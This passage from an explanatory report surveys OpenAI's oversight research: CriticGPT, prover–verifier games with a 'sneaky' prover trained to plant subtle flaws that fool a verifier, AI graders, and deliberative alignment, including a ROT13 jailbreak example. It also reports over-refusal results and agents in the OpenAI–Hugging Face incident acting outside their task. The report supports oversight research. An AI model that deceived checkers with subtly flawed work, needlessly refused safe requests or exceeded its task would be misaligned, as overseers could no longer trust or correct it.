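The researchers also tested on planted bugs held out of the training data. ChatGPT caught many more of these than the contractors did, and CriticGPT caught the most. The researchers plotted these results without printing exact percentages, but another of their charts shows the models' catch rates at around 70% to 80%. Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to the contractors' more than 80% of the time. The researchers estimated that a model without the special training would have needed about 30 times as much computing in its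 original training to match CriticGPT at catching these bugs.

The researchers gave three reasons for the contractors' poor results. The most important was that the contractors made fewer comments. They also often lacked knowledge of a particular Python library, and some of the bugs were very hard to find. The researchers thought it was surely possible to find people who would beat the models, but RLHF depends on the raters a company actually employs, so the contractors were the right comparison for this purpose.

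Leike (2024) was more cautious about the results in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a talk he gave after leaving OpenAI. He said the critic would "of course" do well on the planted bugs in the test, because they came from the same process as those in the training data. He also thought the comparison with ChatGPT was somewhat unfair, because ChatGPT did not follow exactly the instructions that the contractors had on what a good critique should look like.

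The natural bugs are a better test of how far the critic's ability carries over. These were mistakes that ChatGPT had really made and that an earlier rater had caught and described. The best-known result from the project comes from this test, and published accounts of it disagree. According to the abstract, raters preferred the model's critiques to human critiques in 63% of cases, and SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s CriticGPT uses generative AI to spot errors in generative AI’s outputs* (2024) reported the figure the same way. In OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), its announcement of the work, 63% is how often trainers preferred CriticGPT's critiques to ChatGPT's, and The Decoder repeated that version. Both are right. The appendix to the paper lists the two comparisons separately, and they happen to round to the same number:

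| Comparison on natural bugs | Raters preferred the former | 69% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| CriticGPT against a person | 62.8% | 60.5–65.1% |
| CriticGPT against ChatGPT | 62.7% | 59.6–65.8% |
| A person with CriticGPT against a person alone | 60.4% | 58.0–62.8% |

The intervals are narrow partly because they are 69% intervals, extending about one standard error on either side of the estimate. The usual 95% intervals would be about twice as wide and would still lie well above 50%.

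CriticGPT's critiques were preferred to human ones more than 80% of the time on planted bugs and 63% of the time on natural bugs, but both comparisons are biased. Planted bugs favour CriticGPT because it trained on bugs of that kind. The natural bugs were all mistakes that a person had already caught, which favours people and leaves out the bugs nobody noticed, where a critic might help most.

### People working with the critic

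In the team experiments, the researchers filled in the contractor's form with CriticGPT's critique before the contractor started. Contractors often kept or deleted its comments but seldom added new ones. They mainly filtered the model's output, which explains most of the teams' results. The teams' critiques were much more comprehensive than those of people working alone, but no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's. They contained fewer invented bugs and nitpicks than CriticGPT's, though more than those of people working alone. At the same level of comprehensiveness, the teams made fewer false claims than the models did, even when the researchers adjusted the length modifier.

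OpenAI wrote in its announcement that people with CriticGPT's help "outperform those without help 60% of the time". This refers to the 60.4% in the table, which is how often another contractor, reading two written critiques of the same code, preferred the one from the assisted person. It does not show that assisted people rated the code itself more accurately, which is what RLHF needs.

The researchers had tested accuracy directly in an earlier experiment, using pairs of solutions to difficult programming-contest problems. One solution in each pair passed the official tests and the other failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct one without running the code, and some also saw a critique of each solution. Those who saw critiques did slightly better, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Leike called this the real test of the method and described the result as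 "a resounding 'maybe'".

McAleese and colleagues suspected that the critic was too weak for the task. To find problems hard enough for the contractors, they had to sample many solutions from the model, while the critic got only one attempt at each. They also used an early critic without the search procedure. A stronger critic might do better, and Leike hoped someone would repeat the experiment with a better model. There is good evidence that CriticGPT helps people write better critiques, but only weak evidence that it helps them judge code correctly.

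### Errors in answers rated "flawless"

The researchers also ran CriticGPT on a large part of ChatGPT's training data that a rater had marked as flawless. Most of these answers had nothing to do with code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer with the critique in hand. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the answer had a problem that substantially lowered its rating. When a second rater reviewed "flawless" answers without a critique, they rated them that poorly only 6% of the time. According to the abstract, CriticGPT found hundreds of errors in total.

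The result suggests that a critic can direct reviewers to answers worth rechecking. Reviewers who read CriticGPT's comments on 500 answers it flagged would downgrade about 120 of them (24%), while reviewers who reread 500 "flawless" answers without help would downgrade about 30 (6%). The fourfold difference doesn't measure how much critiques improve people's judgment, though, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged. Some reviewers may also have believed problems that CriticGPT invented, and these answers had no planted bugs to check against.

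### Limits

All of this assumes that better critiques lead to a better model. A direct test would train two models with RLHF, one on ratings from people who used the critic and one on ratings from people who worked alone, and compare the models' code. McAleese and colleagues did not run this test because of its cost. They noted that the assumption could fail if a critic removes some human biases but introduces new ones that affect every rater in the same way.

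Invented bugs could teach the reward model to prefer worse code. Suppose ten raters compare a correct program with a slightly worse one, and the critic warns all of them about a nonexistent bug in the correct program. If six believe the warning and choose the other program, the reward model learns to score the correct program ln(6/4), or about 0.41, lower. Adding raters would not fix the error, because they would all read the same warning. OpenAI acknowledged that its trainers sometimes made mistakes after seeing invented bugs. The researchers wrote that their method reduced the number of invented bugs and nitpicks but that the rate was "still quite high". In one of their samples, CriticGPT made at least one wrong comment on a short encryption program that a person had written for an earlier study.

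The planted bugs are more severe on average, and harder for people to catch, than the mistakes a model makes by itself. The critic also learned not to report several kinds of error that were rare among the planted bugs, which hurt its results on natural bugs. McAleese and colleagues suggested training models to plant the bugs, because a model's deliberate mistakes might look more like its accidental ones. Leike wanted to go further and train models to make flaws as subtle and severe as possible, to test any oversight method.

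The code was short, with altered answers averaging about 400 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and 95% of them having 660 or fewer. CriticGPT could not look at other files in a project. A real bug may be the combined effect of several lines that each look correct, and a critic that attaches each comment to one quoted passage is badly suited to explaining it. The researchers did not study such bugs. OpenAI added that even an expert with a critic's help may be unable to judge an extremely complex answer.

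Outsiders could not check much of this. McAleese and colleagues did not release their data, as Saunders and colleagues had in 2022, because it came from the material that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. Such public data are scarce because having experts find and explain each error is slow and expensive. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) later published five sets of long answers in *FindTheFlaws*, on subjects including medicine, law and programming, in which experts had confirmed the reasoning or marked the errors. Part of the programming set consists of arguments that reach the right verdict on a program for the wrong reason. A critic that learns to sound convincing could produce many of these, and a test that scores only the verdict would count them as successes.

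### The plan to use it

OpenAI wrote in its announcement that it was "beginning the work to integrate CriticGPT‑like models into our RLHF labeling pipeline". Trainers would read critiques while comparing ChatGPT's answers, and people would still supply the ratings. OpenAI also said it planned to scale the work up and put it into practice, but it gave no dates and did not say how much of the labelling the critics would cover. In December 2025, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues wrote in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that CriticGPT itself "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice". The 2024 announcement is first-hand evidence that OpenAI had started to bring critics into its training process, but not that it finished.

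## Prover–verifier training for solutions that are easy to check (July 2024)

Critics help people find errors in an existing answer. On 17 July 2024, three weeks after CriticGPT, OpenAI published a method for training a model to write answers that are easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a strong model to write solutions to maths problems that a much weaker model could check. People also checked these solutions more accurately, although the training used no human ratings of clarity. The work came from OpenAI's Superalignment Games team.

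The researchers aimed for legibility, their term for how easily a person or a weaker model can check whether a solution is correct. A legible solution sets out steps that a reader can follow well enough to notice an error, even if the model reached its answer another way. OpenAI could have rewarded clear writing through RLHF, but that requires raters who can judge the answers. A small model can replace a rater at lower cost, and researchers can make it weaker or stronger to see how the gap in ability between writer and checker matters.

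### The game of 2021

The idea comes from the theory of computation, where an interactive proof is an exchange in which a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a limited verifier that the answer to a yes-or-no question is "yes". The system must be complete, meaning that some prover can always convince the verifier when the answer is "yes", and sound, meaning that no prover can do so when the answer is "no". For example, if someone claims that a Sudoku puzzle has a solution, a filled-in grid is easy to check however hard it was to find, and no grid will pass if the puzzle has no solution.

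*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) turned this into a way of training neural networks. The verifier earns reward for answering correctly, and the prover earns reward whenever the verifier answers "yes", whether or not that is correct. The prover therefore helps the verifier when the correct answer is "yes" and misleads it when the correct answer is "no", so the verifier does best by relying only on what it can confirm itself.

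In one test, the two networks had to determine the colour of a small plus sign in an image of red and blue squares. The verifier could look at only part of the image, and the prover chose which part. When the plus had the colour the prover was arguing for, the prover sent its position. Otherwise it sent the position of the patch that looked most like such a plus, and the verifier rejected it. The researchers then froze the verifier and kept training the prover to fool it, but at least 99% of the verifier's "yes" answers were still right. A second verifier, trained with a prover that argued only for the right answer, accepted the false claims.

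Anil and colleagues analysed eight versions of the game, which differ in who commits to a strategy first and in when the players see the problem. They found that a good result is guaranteed only when the verifier commits first, before it sees the problem, because it then needs a rule that holds up against the best reply any prover can find. If the prover commits first, the verifier can exploit anything the prover's messages give away, so the prover does best by sending messages that carry no information. If the verifier sees the problem before it commits, it can settle on the right answer to that problem and never learn to check anything. If both commit at the same time, good play is stable, but so is play in which the verifier ignores the prover.

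### Helpful and sneaky provers

A maths problem has many possible answers, so Kirchner and colleagues had the prover choose an answer and write a solution that leads to it. One prover model plays two roles, depending on its instructions:

- The helpful prover earns reward for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly.
- The sneaky prover earns reward for wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly.

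The verifier is a much smaller model that learns to score correct solutions above wrong ones. The researchers adapted the two older conditions. Completeness means that the helpful prover's solutions are always correct and the verifier accepts them. Soundness means that the verifier rejects every wrong solution that any prover of the same kind could write. Limiting soundness to the same kind of prover keeps it achievable, since the verifier only has to reject wrong solutions from the kind of model whose answers people will actually use.

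Kirchner and colleagues proved that the two conditions hold exactly when a verifier-first game is at equilibrium, provided that the prover can be any function. Real neural networks do not meet that assumption, and training may never reach an equilibrium. The researchers therefore looked for approximations: a helpful prover that is usually right and a verifier that withstands a limited set of attacks. Hammond and Adam-Day later proved similar results for approximate equilibria, which are closer to what training can reach, in *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024).

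### One round of training

The problems came from GSM, a public set of grade-school word problems, plus 100,000 similar ones that the researchers generated with ChatGPT. All the models belonged to the GPT-4 family. In the main experiments, the verifier's original training had taken about a thousandth of the computing that the prover's had. Both models had also had a little extra training on maths that people had written out. The prover trained on half of the problems and the verifier on the other half. Each round went as follows:

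1. The researchers collected solutions for the verifier to learn from, half of them correct and half wrong. In the first round these came from the prover before any reinforcement learning, so the wrong ones were its natural mistakes.
2. The verifier trained on pairs of solutions to the same problem, using the formula that ties a reward model's scores to raters' preferences. The known answer took the place of the raters' votes.
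3. The prover trained by reinforcement learning against the verifier's scores, playing the helpful role about half of the time. In the sneaky role, its instructions told it to put a subtle flaw into the solution and presented this as a study aid for the user.
4. The round ended when the sneaky prover's wrong solutions scored as high as the helpful prover's correct ones. The researchers added samples from both roles to the verifier's training data, reset both models to their starting point and began again.

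Because of the reset, the verifier's training data are the only thing that changes from round to round.

The reward for a solution depends on how its verifier score compares with the average for the batch of solutions that the prover wrote for the same problem in the same role. If the score is at or below the average, the reward is −1. If it is above the average, the reward is the distance from the average, positive if the solution fits the role and negative if it doesn't.

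OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), uses this problem: Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Aliya is 3. How old is the father? The three solutions below are close to ones OpenAI published.

- Clear and correct: Aliya is 3. Shawna is three times as old, so she is 3 × 3 = 9. Her father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 5 × 9 = 45.
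- Terse and correct: Shawna is 3² = 9, so her father is 45.
- Persuasive and wrong: Aliya is 3, so Shawna is 3 × 5 = 15. Her father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 5 × 15 = 75.

Both multiplications in the last solution are right, but the first uses the father's number where it should use Shawna's. Suppose the prover wrote the same three solutions in each role, and the verifier scores them 2.0, 0.2 and 1.4, for an average of 1.2.

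| Solution | Verifier's score | Distance from average | Helpful prover's reward | Sneaky prover's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, correct | 2.0 | +0.8 | +0.8 | −0.8 |
| Terse, correct | 0.2 | −1.0 | −1 | −1 |
| Persuasive, wrong | 1.4 | +0.2 | −0.2 | +0.2 |

The helpful prover learns to write out its steps, and the sneaky prover learns that putting the father's number in the wrong place is a promising trick. In the next round, the verifier trains on solutions like the wrong one, labeled as wrong. If the verifier's scores are then 2.0, 0.4 and 0.0, the average is 0.8, and the sneaky prover gets −1 for the same trick and has to find another.

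The helpful prover gets a lower reward for the terse correct solution than for the persuasive wrong one. This conflicts with the theory, which requires any solution that fits the prover's role to get a higher reward than any that does not, but it worked better in practice. The researchers also tried a reward that follows the theory, giving the verifier's score to solutions that fit the role and −2 to all others. With that reward, the verifier did not steadily become harder for the sneaky prover to fool.

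Their explanation is that the two roles quickly drifted into different styles, so a verifier can learn to recognise the sneaky style without checking any maths. They tested this by training a very small classifier to tell which role had written a solution. Under the theoretically correct reward, the two roles stayed easy to tell apart throughout. Under the main reward, the classifier was almost perfect by the end of the first round but no better than guessing by the last round.

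### What changed over the rounds

The sneaky prover's early wrong solutions were often absurd. One problem asked how many of 120 glasses of lemonade were left after Alex sold 60% of them. The verifier gave a high score to a solution from the first rounds that discussed the meaning of the word "lemonade" and Alex's motives for several paragraphs. By the fourth round, the errors were small and local. In a problem about sharing the cost of paint, the sneaky prover correctly added up the areas to 1,150 square feet and divided by the 400 square feet that a gallon covers, but wrote 3.25 instead of 2.875. It therefore rounded up to four gallons instead of three, and every later step followed correctly.

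The researchers had GPT-4 rate short portions of the sneaky solutions for validity. Over the training rounds, the average rating rose while the lowest rating in each solution stayed very low, which is consistent with a single flaw in otherwise sound work. Kirchner and colleagues suggested that a sneaky prover could supply the flawed answers for training critics, which OpenAI had paid people to produce for CriticGPT.

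The verifier became harder to fool over five rounds of training. The researchers tested this with new attackers that played only the sneaky role, in case the main results depended on one model playing both the helpful and sneaky roles. In later rounds, the attackers generally needed more training steps to find a wrong solution that the verifier would score highly. After the first round, a verifier one-hundredth the size of the prover resisted every attack within the 8,000 steps allowed. One a thousandth of the size remained exploitable until the fifth round. In another test, the verifier chose the best of several solutions by the helpful prover, exactly half of which were correct, and it chose a correct one more often in later rounds.

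The verifier's size mattered at the extremes, but results were much the same with verifiers between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's size. At one ten-thousandth, training was unstable and the prover wrote repetitive nonsense, perhaps because the verifier was too weak to check anything. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust, and the prover's solutions were accurate but hard to read. The researchers suspected that a sneaky prover can too easily predict the mistakes of a model like itself. The same problem could also arise with human judges, given the weak-to-strong paper's concern that future models will be good at predicting human mistakes.

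### The timed human checks

For comparison, the researchers trained the prover without a verifier, rewarding only correct answers. Accuracy rose sharply, but the solutions grew longer as the model worked each problem in several ways. Later in training, the solutions became largely unintelligible while still ending in the right answer.

They then asked 75 contractors to judge whether solutions were correct, with 45 seconds for each and no calculator, scratch paper or outside help. After dropping four contractors who did no better than chance, they had 15,983 judgments. The contractors were less accurate and slower on solutions optimised only for correctness than on solutions from the starting model. OpenAI reported nearly twice as many errors. The decline was worst on problems that the model itself often got wrong, where a reader's check is most needed.

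Solutions from the helpful prover became easier to judge over the rounds. By the last round, people judged them about as accurately as the starting model's solutions, although the helpful prover solved many more problems. The training therefore preserved the legibility that the model had acquired from human-written maths, rather than improving on it. People made roughly half as many errors judging these solutions as they did judging solutions optimised only for correctness.

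The main human study was reasonably careful. Each contractor saw a balanced, randomly assigned mix of correct and wrong solutions, worked for at most four hours, and was not told which of their judgments were right. However, the study excluded the roughly one-third of problems for which the model's solutions were all correct or all wrong. The evidence that the sneaky prover also got better at fooling people is weaker. It comes from an earlier pilot with ten contractors, who saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue could have changed their scores.

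The same pilot is the only human test of a simpler method, which gave the prover no roles and trained it only to raise the verifier's score, as in RLHF. The verifier became somewhat harder to exploit, but people were not significantly better at judging the solutions. So there is no good evidence on how much of the benefit to people comes from the sneaky role.

The experiment shows that clearer steps help hurried readers who have the necessary knowledge, but it doesn't show that they help readers who lack it. Someone given 45 seconds for a grade-school problem could solve it with five minutes, whereas more time may not help a person reading a solution in a field they don't know.

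### The legibility tax

The helpful prover was less accurate than the prover trained only for correct answers, a loss the researchers call the legibility tax. OpenAI said the helpful prover achieved half the improvement that training for correctness alone produced. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the two accuracies as 60% and 80%. Together, these figures imply that the starting model solved about 40% of the problems.

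Kirchner and colleagues thought the legibility tax might be smaller than it looked, for two reasons. First, the model trained for correctness passed through earlier stages that were less accurate but easier to read, so stopping training early might give a good compromise, although they knew of no principled way to choose when to stop. Second, the prover had to work out the answer and explain it in the same solution, and a model that isn't allowed to ramble or try a second method might solve fewer problems.

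"Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs" proposed training one model to solve the problem in whatever way works and another to rewrite its working as a clear solution. This would also leave the first model's reasoning alone. The researchers feared that training the reasoning could teach a model to hide its intentions, and a similar concern was behind OpenAI's later policy of not training its models' written reasoning.

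Kim and Lee, at the Korean university KAIST, tried a version of this proposal. They trained a solver for accuracy and then froze it. A second model, the translator, rewrites the solver's working, alternating between a faithful role and a sneaky one. The faithful translator has to keep the solver's answer and convince the verifier, but it loses reward for being convincing when the solver was wrong. The sneaky translator has to argue for a wrong answer, and it is given the correct answer so that it can avoid it.

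They also changed the definition of completeness, which in the 2024 paper required the prover to be right every time. Under their definition, a system can get some problems wrong and still be checkable, as long as the verifier accepts its correct solutions and rejects its incorrect ones. They proved that their game reaches equilibrium exactly when the translator keeps the solver's answers and the verifier meets both conditions.

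The experiment was small, with 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 as the solver and translator and a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier. On 1,024 test problems, the solver got 57.0% right alone and 56.9% with the translator. Kim and Lee's own version of the ordinary game reached 22.3%, starting from a model that got 9.6%.

This is weaker evidence than it looks. The translator's instructions gave it the solver's final answer and told it to end with that answer, so the system could keep its accuracy by copying. The 22.3% probably overstates the usual legibility tax, since that prover had no separate space to reason before writing its solution. Kim and Lee acknowledged that the lack of this space might be another main cause of the gap.

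Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check, which is the more important question. They observed that the translations became shorter and better structured. In one of their published examples, the problem is to find how many books a library lent in total if it lent 42 yesterday and three times as many today. The untrained translator's solution was long-winded but complete. After eight rounds, the faithful translator wrote that yesterday's figure was 42 and today's was 126, then gave the answer as 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translator wrote the same two steps and gave the answer as 126. A reader who followed the steps could easily find the wrong solution more coherent than the right one. The verifier may have been rewarding something other than complete reasoning, though one example is weak evidence for that.

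### Tasks without known answers

Every reward in the game depends on knowing which solutions are correct. If the answer key wrongly listed 75 as the age of Shawna's father, the helpful prover in the example would earn +0.2 for the persuasive wrong solution, and the verifier would learn to accept it. A consistent bias in the key would train the prover to repeat the same error and the verifier to accept it.

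A developer with a reliable answer key can grade a solution without reading it, so the training is most valuable if models also learn to write checkable solutions to problems without a key. Kirchner and colleagues hoped that training on varied subjects would produce this, and cited the weak-to-strong results as a reason for optimism, but they trained on one dataset and did not test it. For problems without a trusted answer, they suggested that the verifier could use other signals, such as whether a model gives the same answer repeatedly or how convincing its argument is, though both can favour a common mistake.

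Some judgments are also hard to put into words. A person can recognise a face without being able to say how, and a model trained to justify such a judgment might invent a plausible explanation.

Mathematical proofs are an intermediate case, because they follow strict rules but have no single final number to compare with an answer key. In Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?*, OpenAI researcher Hsu said that reasoning models had previously been very good at tasks that are easy to verify, and that proofs are not trivial to evaluate. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions*, on its attempts at a set of research problems in early 2026, described them as a setting where correctness is "nontrivial to verify".

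By August 2026 OpenAI had another way of checking such work. *1st August 2026* (Willison, 2026) describes ten new results in mathematics and computer science that OpenAI published along with versions in Lean, a language in which a computer program checks every step of a proof. Lean needs neither an answer key nor training, and it is far harder to fool than a small neural network. Where people can state a problem formally, it checks solutions better than the 2024 method could. But a proof that Lean accepts may still be unreadable, and most of what people ask of a model, such as legal advice or a project plan, has no formal statement to check against.

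The game also does not involve the people who later read the solutions. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), prover–verifier games in machine learning have mainly been used for training, and these readers may make mistakes that the verifier did not. That paper instead studies a person who questions a finished model about its answer and can err by accepting a wrong answer or rejecting a right one. Kirchner and colleagues had pointed out that their prover sends a single message, and that letting the verifier ask questions should make training much more efficient.

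### The search for a sequel

OpenAI appears to have published no direct sequel by late 2026. In spring 2026, the *OpenAI Research* feed, an unofficial copy of the company's research index, contained 31 items, none of them about prover–verifier games or legible solutions. The closest were about monitoring a model's reasoning, how far models can control that reasoning, and training models to confess their mistakes. The nine newest items on OpenAI's own index at the end of August 2026 did not include a sequel, and neither did the two posts on the front page of its alignment blog in late November.

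These lists are incomplete. The unofficial feed omits even the July 2024 announcement, and none of the lists would include a paper that the researchers published only elsewhere. OpenAI's silence has meant a little more since it opened its alignment blog, where it could have published a small follow-up or a failed attempt. The blog's introduction, *Hello World*, describes it as a place for work that "otherwise wouldn't have been published".

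Departures are one possible reason for a halt. The 2024 paper notes that three of its six authors, including Leike, did the work while at OpenAI, which implies they had left by the time it came out. Work on trained verifiers may also have continued without the legibility goal. The Decoder reported that OpenAI was relying on a "universal verifier" to rate model output in training, but a system that scores answers need not make them easier for people to read.

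## AI graders inside OpenAI's training (2024–2026)

CriticGPT wrote comments on an answer, and a person who read them still chose the rating. An AI grader scores another model's output itself, and the score goes directly into training or evaluation. This difference matters most when the AI is wrong. A human rater who suspects that a critic has invented a bug can run the code and ignore the comment. If a grader makes the same mistake, reinforcement learning trains the model on the bad score, and people may never see the error. However, an AI grader can score every answer in a training run, and developers can update it by editing its instructions.

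Reward models in RLHF learn to score answers from people's preferences. The graders that OpenAI has described apply written rules instead, so people exercise their judgment by writing the rules and testing whether the grader follows them.

OpenAI used graders of this kind before it had a Superalignment team. In July 2024, about a week after the prover–verifier paper, the company announced a method called rule-based rewards. According to OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*, it had used the method in safety training since GPT-4 launched in March 2023 and planned to keep using it. OpenAI was therefore using AI graders in production training more than a year before it published CriticGPT.

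### Rule-based rewards

Safety training is difficult for human raters. A company wants its model to refuse dangerous requests without lecturing and to answer harmless requests that only sound dangerous. Instructions rarely cover every case, so raters fill the gaps with their own preferences. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which some raters favoured answers that referred people who mentioned self-harm to a US suicide hotline, which is no use in other countries. Ratings also go out of date whenever the safety policy changes.

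The method turns the instructions that a human rater would get into a reward:

1. The researchers match each type of request to a type of response. The model should meet a request for advice on violent crime with a short apology and a refusal, a request for methods of self-harm with a more sympathetic refusal, and a harmless request with a normal answer.
2. They break each response type into propositions, which are yes-or-no statements about an answer. One is that it contains a short apology, and another is that it criticises the user's morals. Rules then define which combinations are ideal, less good or unacceptable.
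3. The grader, a language model that stays fixed during training, reads the request, the answer and a proposition. The probability that it gives to "yes" becomes one feature of the answer. The researchers used 18 to 23 features for each response type, including a few that combine several propositions.
4. Another model writes four answers of known quality to each of 6,700 conversations. For a request that the model should refuse, these might be a perfect refusal, two clumsy refusals and an answer with the forbidden content. The researchers use them to find a weight for each feature.
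5. Reinforcement learning then trains the model on the combined score.

The combined score is

total reward = r + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ

where r is the score from an ordinary reward model that learned only about helpfulness, each φ is a feature and each w is its weight. To fit the weights, the researchers took pairs of answers of different quality and minimised

max(0, 1 + total reward of the worse answer − total reward of the better answer)

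This is zero once the better answer leads by at least 1. Suppose someone asks for instructions for a violent crime, every grader verdict is certain, and only two features count, "judgmental" with a weight of −1.5 and "complies" with a weight of −4.

| Answer | Helpfulness score | Judgmental | Complies | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, polite refusal | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Refusal with a lecture | 0.1 | 1 | 0 | −1.4 |
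| Full instructions | 1.5 | 0 | 1 | −2.5 |

The reward model alone would rank the full instructions first. With the weights added, each answer scores more than 1 point above the next. If the weight on "complies" were only −2, the instructions would total −0.5, above the lecture's −1.4. The penalty for that pair would be 1 − 0.5 + 1.4 = 1.9, and the fitting would make the weight more negative.

A laptop can fit the weights in a couple of minutes because there are so few of them. The researchers tuned the grader's instructions using only 518 answers labelled by people. They chose narrow propositions because, in their experience, language models were more accurate at answering specific questions than at rating an answer against a whole policy.

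Mu and colleagues compared three models of roughly GPT-4's size. One was trained without safety data, one with ratings from experienced safety raters, and one with rule-based rewards. Researchers on the team judged the models' answers without knowing which model wrote them. F1 is the harmonic mean of the other two columns, so it falls sharply if either number is low.

| Training | Answers without disallowed content | Safe requests answered | F1 |
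|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human safety ratings | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The model trained on human ratings was the safest, but it refused about one in seven safe requests. Almost all of the grader's advantage over human ratings came from avoiding those refusals. The grader's lead over the model trained without safety data, 97.1 against 95.8, is only slightly larger than the statistical error and could be chance.

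The benefit is clearer on unsafe requests from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. By the researchers' own measure, 69% of answers from the helpfulness-only model, which was trained without safety data, were free of disallowed content, compared with 96% under rule-based rewards and 99.8% with human ratings. That measure reuses the propositions from training, so it could repeat the grader's errors. With Llama Guard 2, a separate safety classifier, the figures were 86%, 95% and 99%. The order is the same, but the gap between the first two models narrows from 27 points to 9.

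The first model that the researchers trained on the human ratings refused every safe request in the test set, because the data contained too few examples of needless refusals with low ratings. The researchers had to fix the data before they could make the comparison. Fixing a similar mistake in a grader only requires changing a rule or a weight.

The training depends on a good enough grader. On the 518 hand-labelled answers, average accuracy was 44%, 68%, 75% and 94% for the four grader sizes, from smallest to largest. The smallest grader had about 0.001% of the largest one's effective training compute. Weak graders mostly taught models to refuse too much, while safety stayed about the same, so a developer who measured only unsafe answers would have missed the failure.

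OpenAI acknowledged that rule-based rewards are hard to apply to subjective tasks, such as writing a good essay, and suggested combining them with human feedback for such tasks. It also warned that moving safety checks from people to AI could reduce human oversight and amplify the grader's biases.

### Deliberative alignment

In December 2024 OpenAI published a method that removed the propositions and gave the judge the policy itself. It used the method on its o-series, beginning with o1. OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024) describes these models as trained with reinforcement learning to produce a long chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) sets out the procedure, which Melody Guan and colleagues developed:

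1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. It gives a reasoning model a set of safety-related requests, each with the relevant part of the written safety policy in the instructions. The model writes a chain of thought that refers to the policy, and then an answer.
3. A judge model that can also see the policy scores the results, and OpenAI discards the poor ones.
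4. OpenAI deletes the policy from the instructions and trains the model on the remaining requests, chains of thought and answers. The model has to learn the policy's content, because it can no longer look it up.
5. Reinforcement learning continues the training, with the same judge scoring new answers against the policy.

OpenAI's example is a request in ROT13, a simple code that replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet. The user asks for an untraceable way to pay for a porn site so that the police cannot find them, and tells the model not to print the decoded message. o1 decodes the text in its reasoning, recognises an attempt to trick it, recalls the rule against helping people break the law, and refuses.

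BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, compares the judge's role to RLHF, but with another AI giving the feedback instead of human labellers. In RLHF and earlier AI-feedback methods, the policy only helped to produce labels, whereas here the trained model also learns the policy's text. OpenAI said the method needed no human-written answers or reasoning, although people still write the policy. The method also depends on the judge's ability more than Mu and colleagues wanted to, since rating an answer against a policy is the kind of broad task on which they had found language models less accurate.

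OpenAI compared o1 with its own GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. It reported that o1 was better both at refusing malicious requests, including jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), and at answering harmless ones. These results are first-hand evidence that the models improved, but o1 differed from GPT-4o in much more than its safety training, so the comparison does not show how much the judge contributed.

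Unsafe behaviour can persist after this training. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) attributes it to the base model, meaning the model before safety training.

### Pachocki's description in 2026

In *An Alien Mind* (September 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, divided the alignment training in current use into two classes. One tries to build on what models learn from their original training text. The other adds rewards for good behaviour to the reinforcement learning that teaches a model to achieve goals. The model's actions are "evaluated (usually by AI)" for consistency with a preference model, a "spec" or a "constitution". Pachocki called this second class a core part of how companies make modern assistants.

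Pachocki was writing about the field, not only about OpenAI, and he did not name the graders or say how much of the scoring they do. His statement is still the broadest OpenAI has made on the subject, because it describes alignment training in general, while the 2024 announcements covered safety policies.

He also wrote that the approach can work very well on average but be brittle, because it depends on how many situations the training covers. His example was the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident (Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models). The agents involved followed a rule against manipulating people, but took other actions that were outside their task and against the spirit of their training. A better grader would not necessarily have prevented this, because a grader can only score the situations that arise in training, and the model has to generalize to the rest.

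### The "universal verifier" reports

Safety policies spell out what a good answer is, but most tasks have no such document. Reinforcement learning had made its fastest progress on tasks a program can check, such as maths problems with known answers. Researchers call other tasks, such as writing an essay, a research plan or a proof in ordinary language, "hard to verify". If a grader could score these reliably, developers could use the same kind of training on most of what people ask of AI.

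In the summer of 2025, press reports suggested that OpenAI had a "universal verifier". The Decoder used the phrase before GPT-5's release, and it appears to come from The Information's reporting. One summary of the reports described a language model that checks a second model's answers by researching them in various sources. The Information also reported, in *Inside OpenAI's Rocky Path to GPT-5*, that o3, a successor to o1, lost most of its published gains when OpenAI turned it into a chat model. The article cited two people involved in the model's development and added that researchers expected advances in reinforcement learning to help.

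In July 2025 an OpenAI model reached gold-medal standard on the problems of that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils that requires full written proofs. The core team, Alex Wei, Sheryl Hsu and Noam Brown, discussed the result in a Sequoia Capital podcast interview, *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*. Wei said the team was excited early on by progress on hard-to-verify tasks, since much of the earlier work in reinforcement learning had concentrated on rewards that are easy to verify. Brown credited Wei with the technique and recalled that colleagues had been sceptical. He said that all of the team's methods, which include those for hard-to-verify tasks, were general-purpose and that OpenAI had used them, or was planning to, in other systems.

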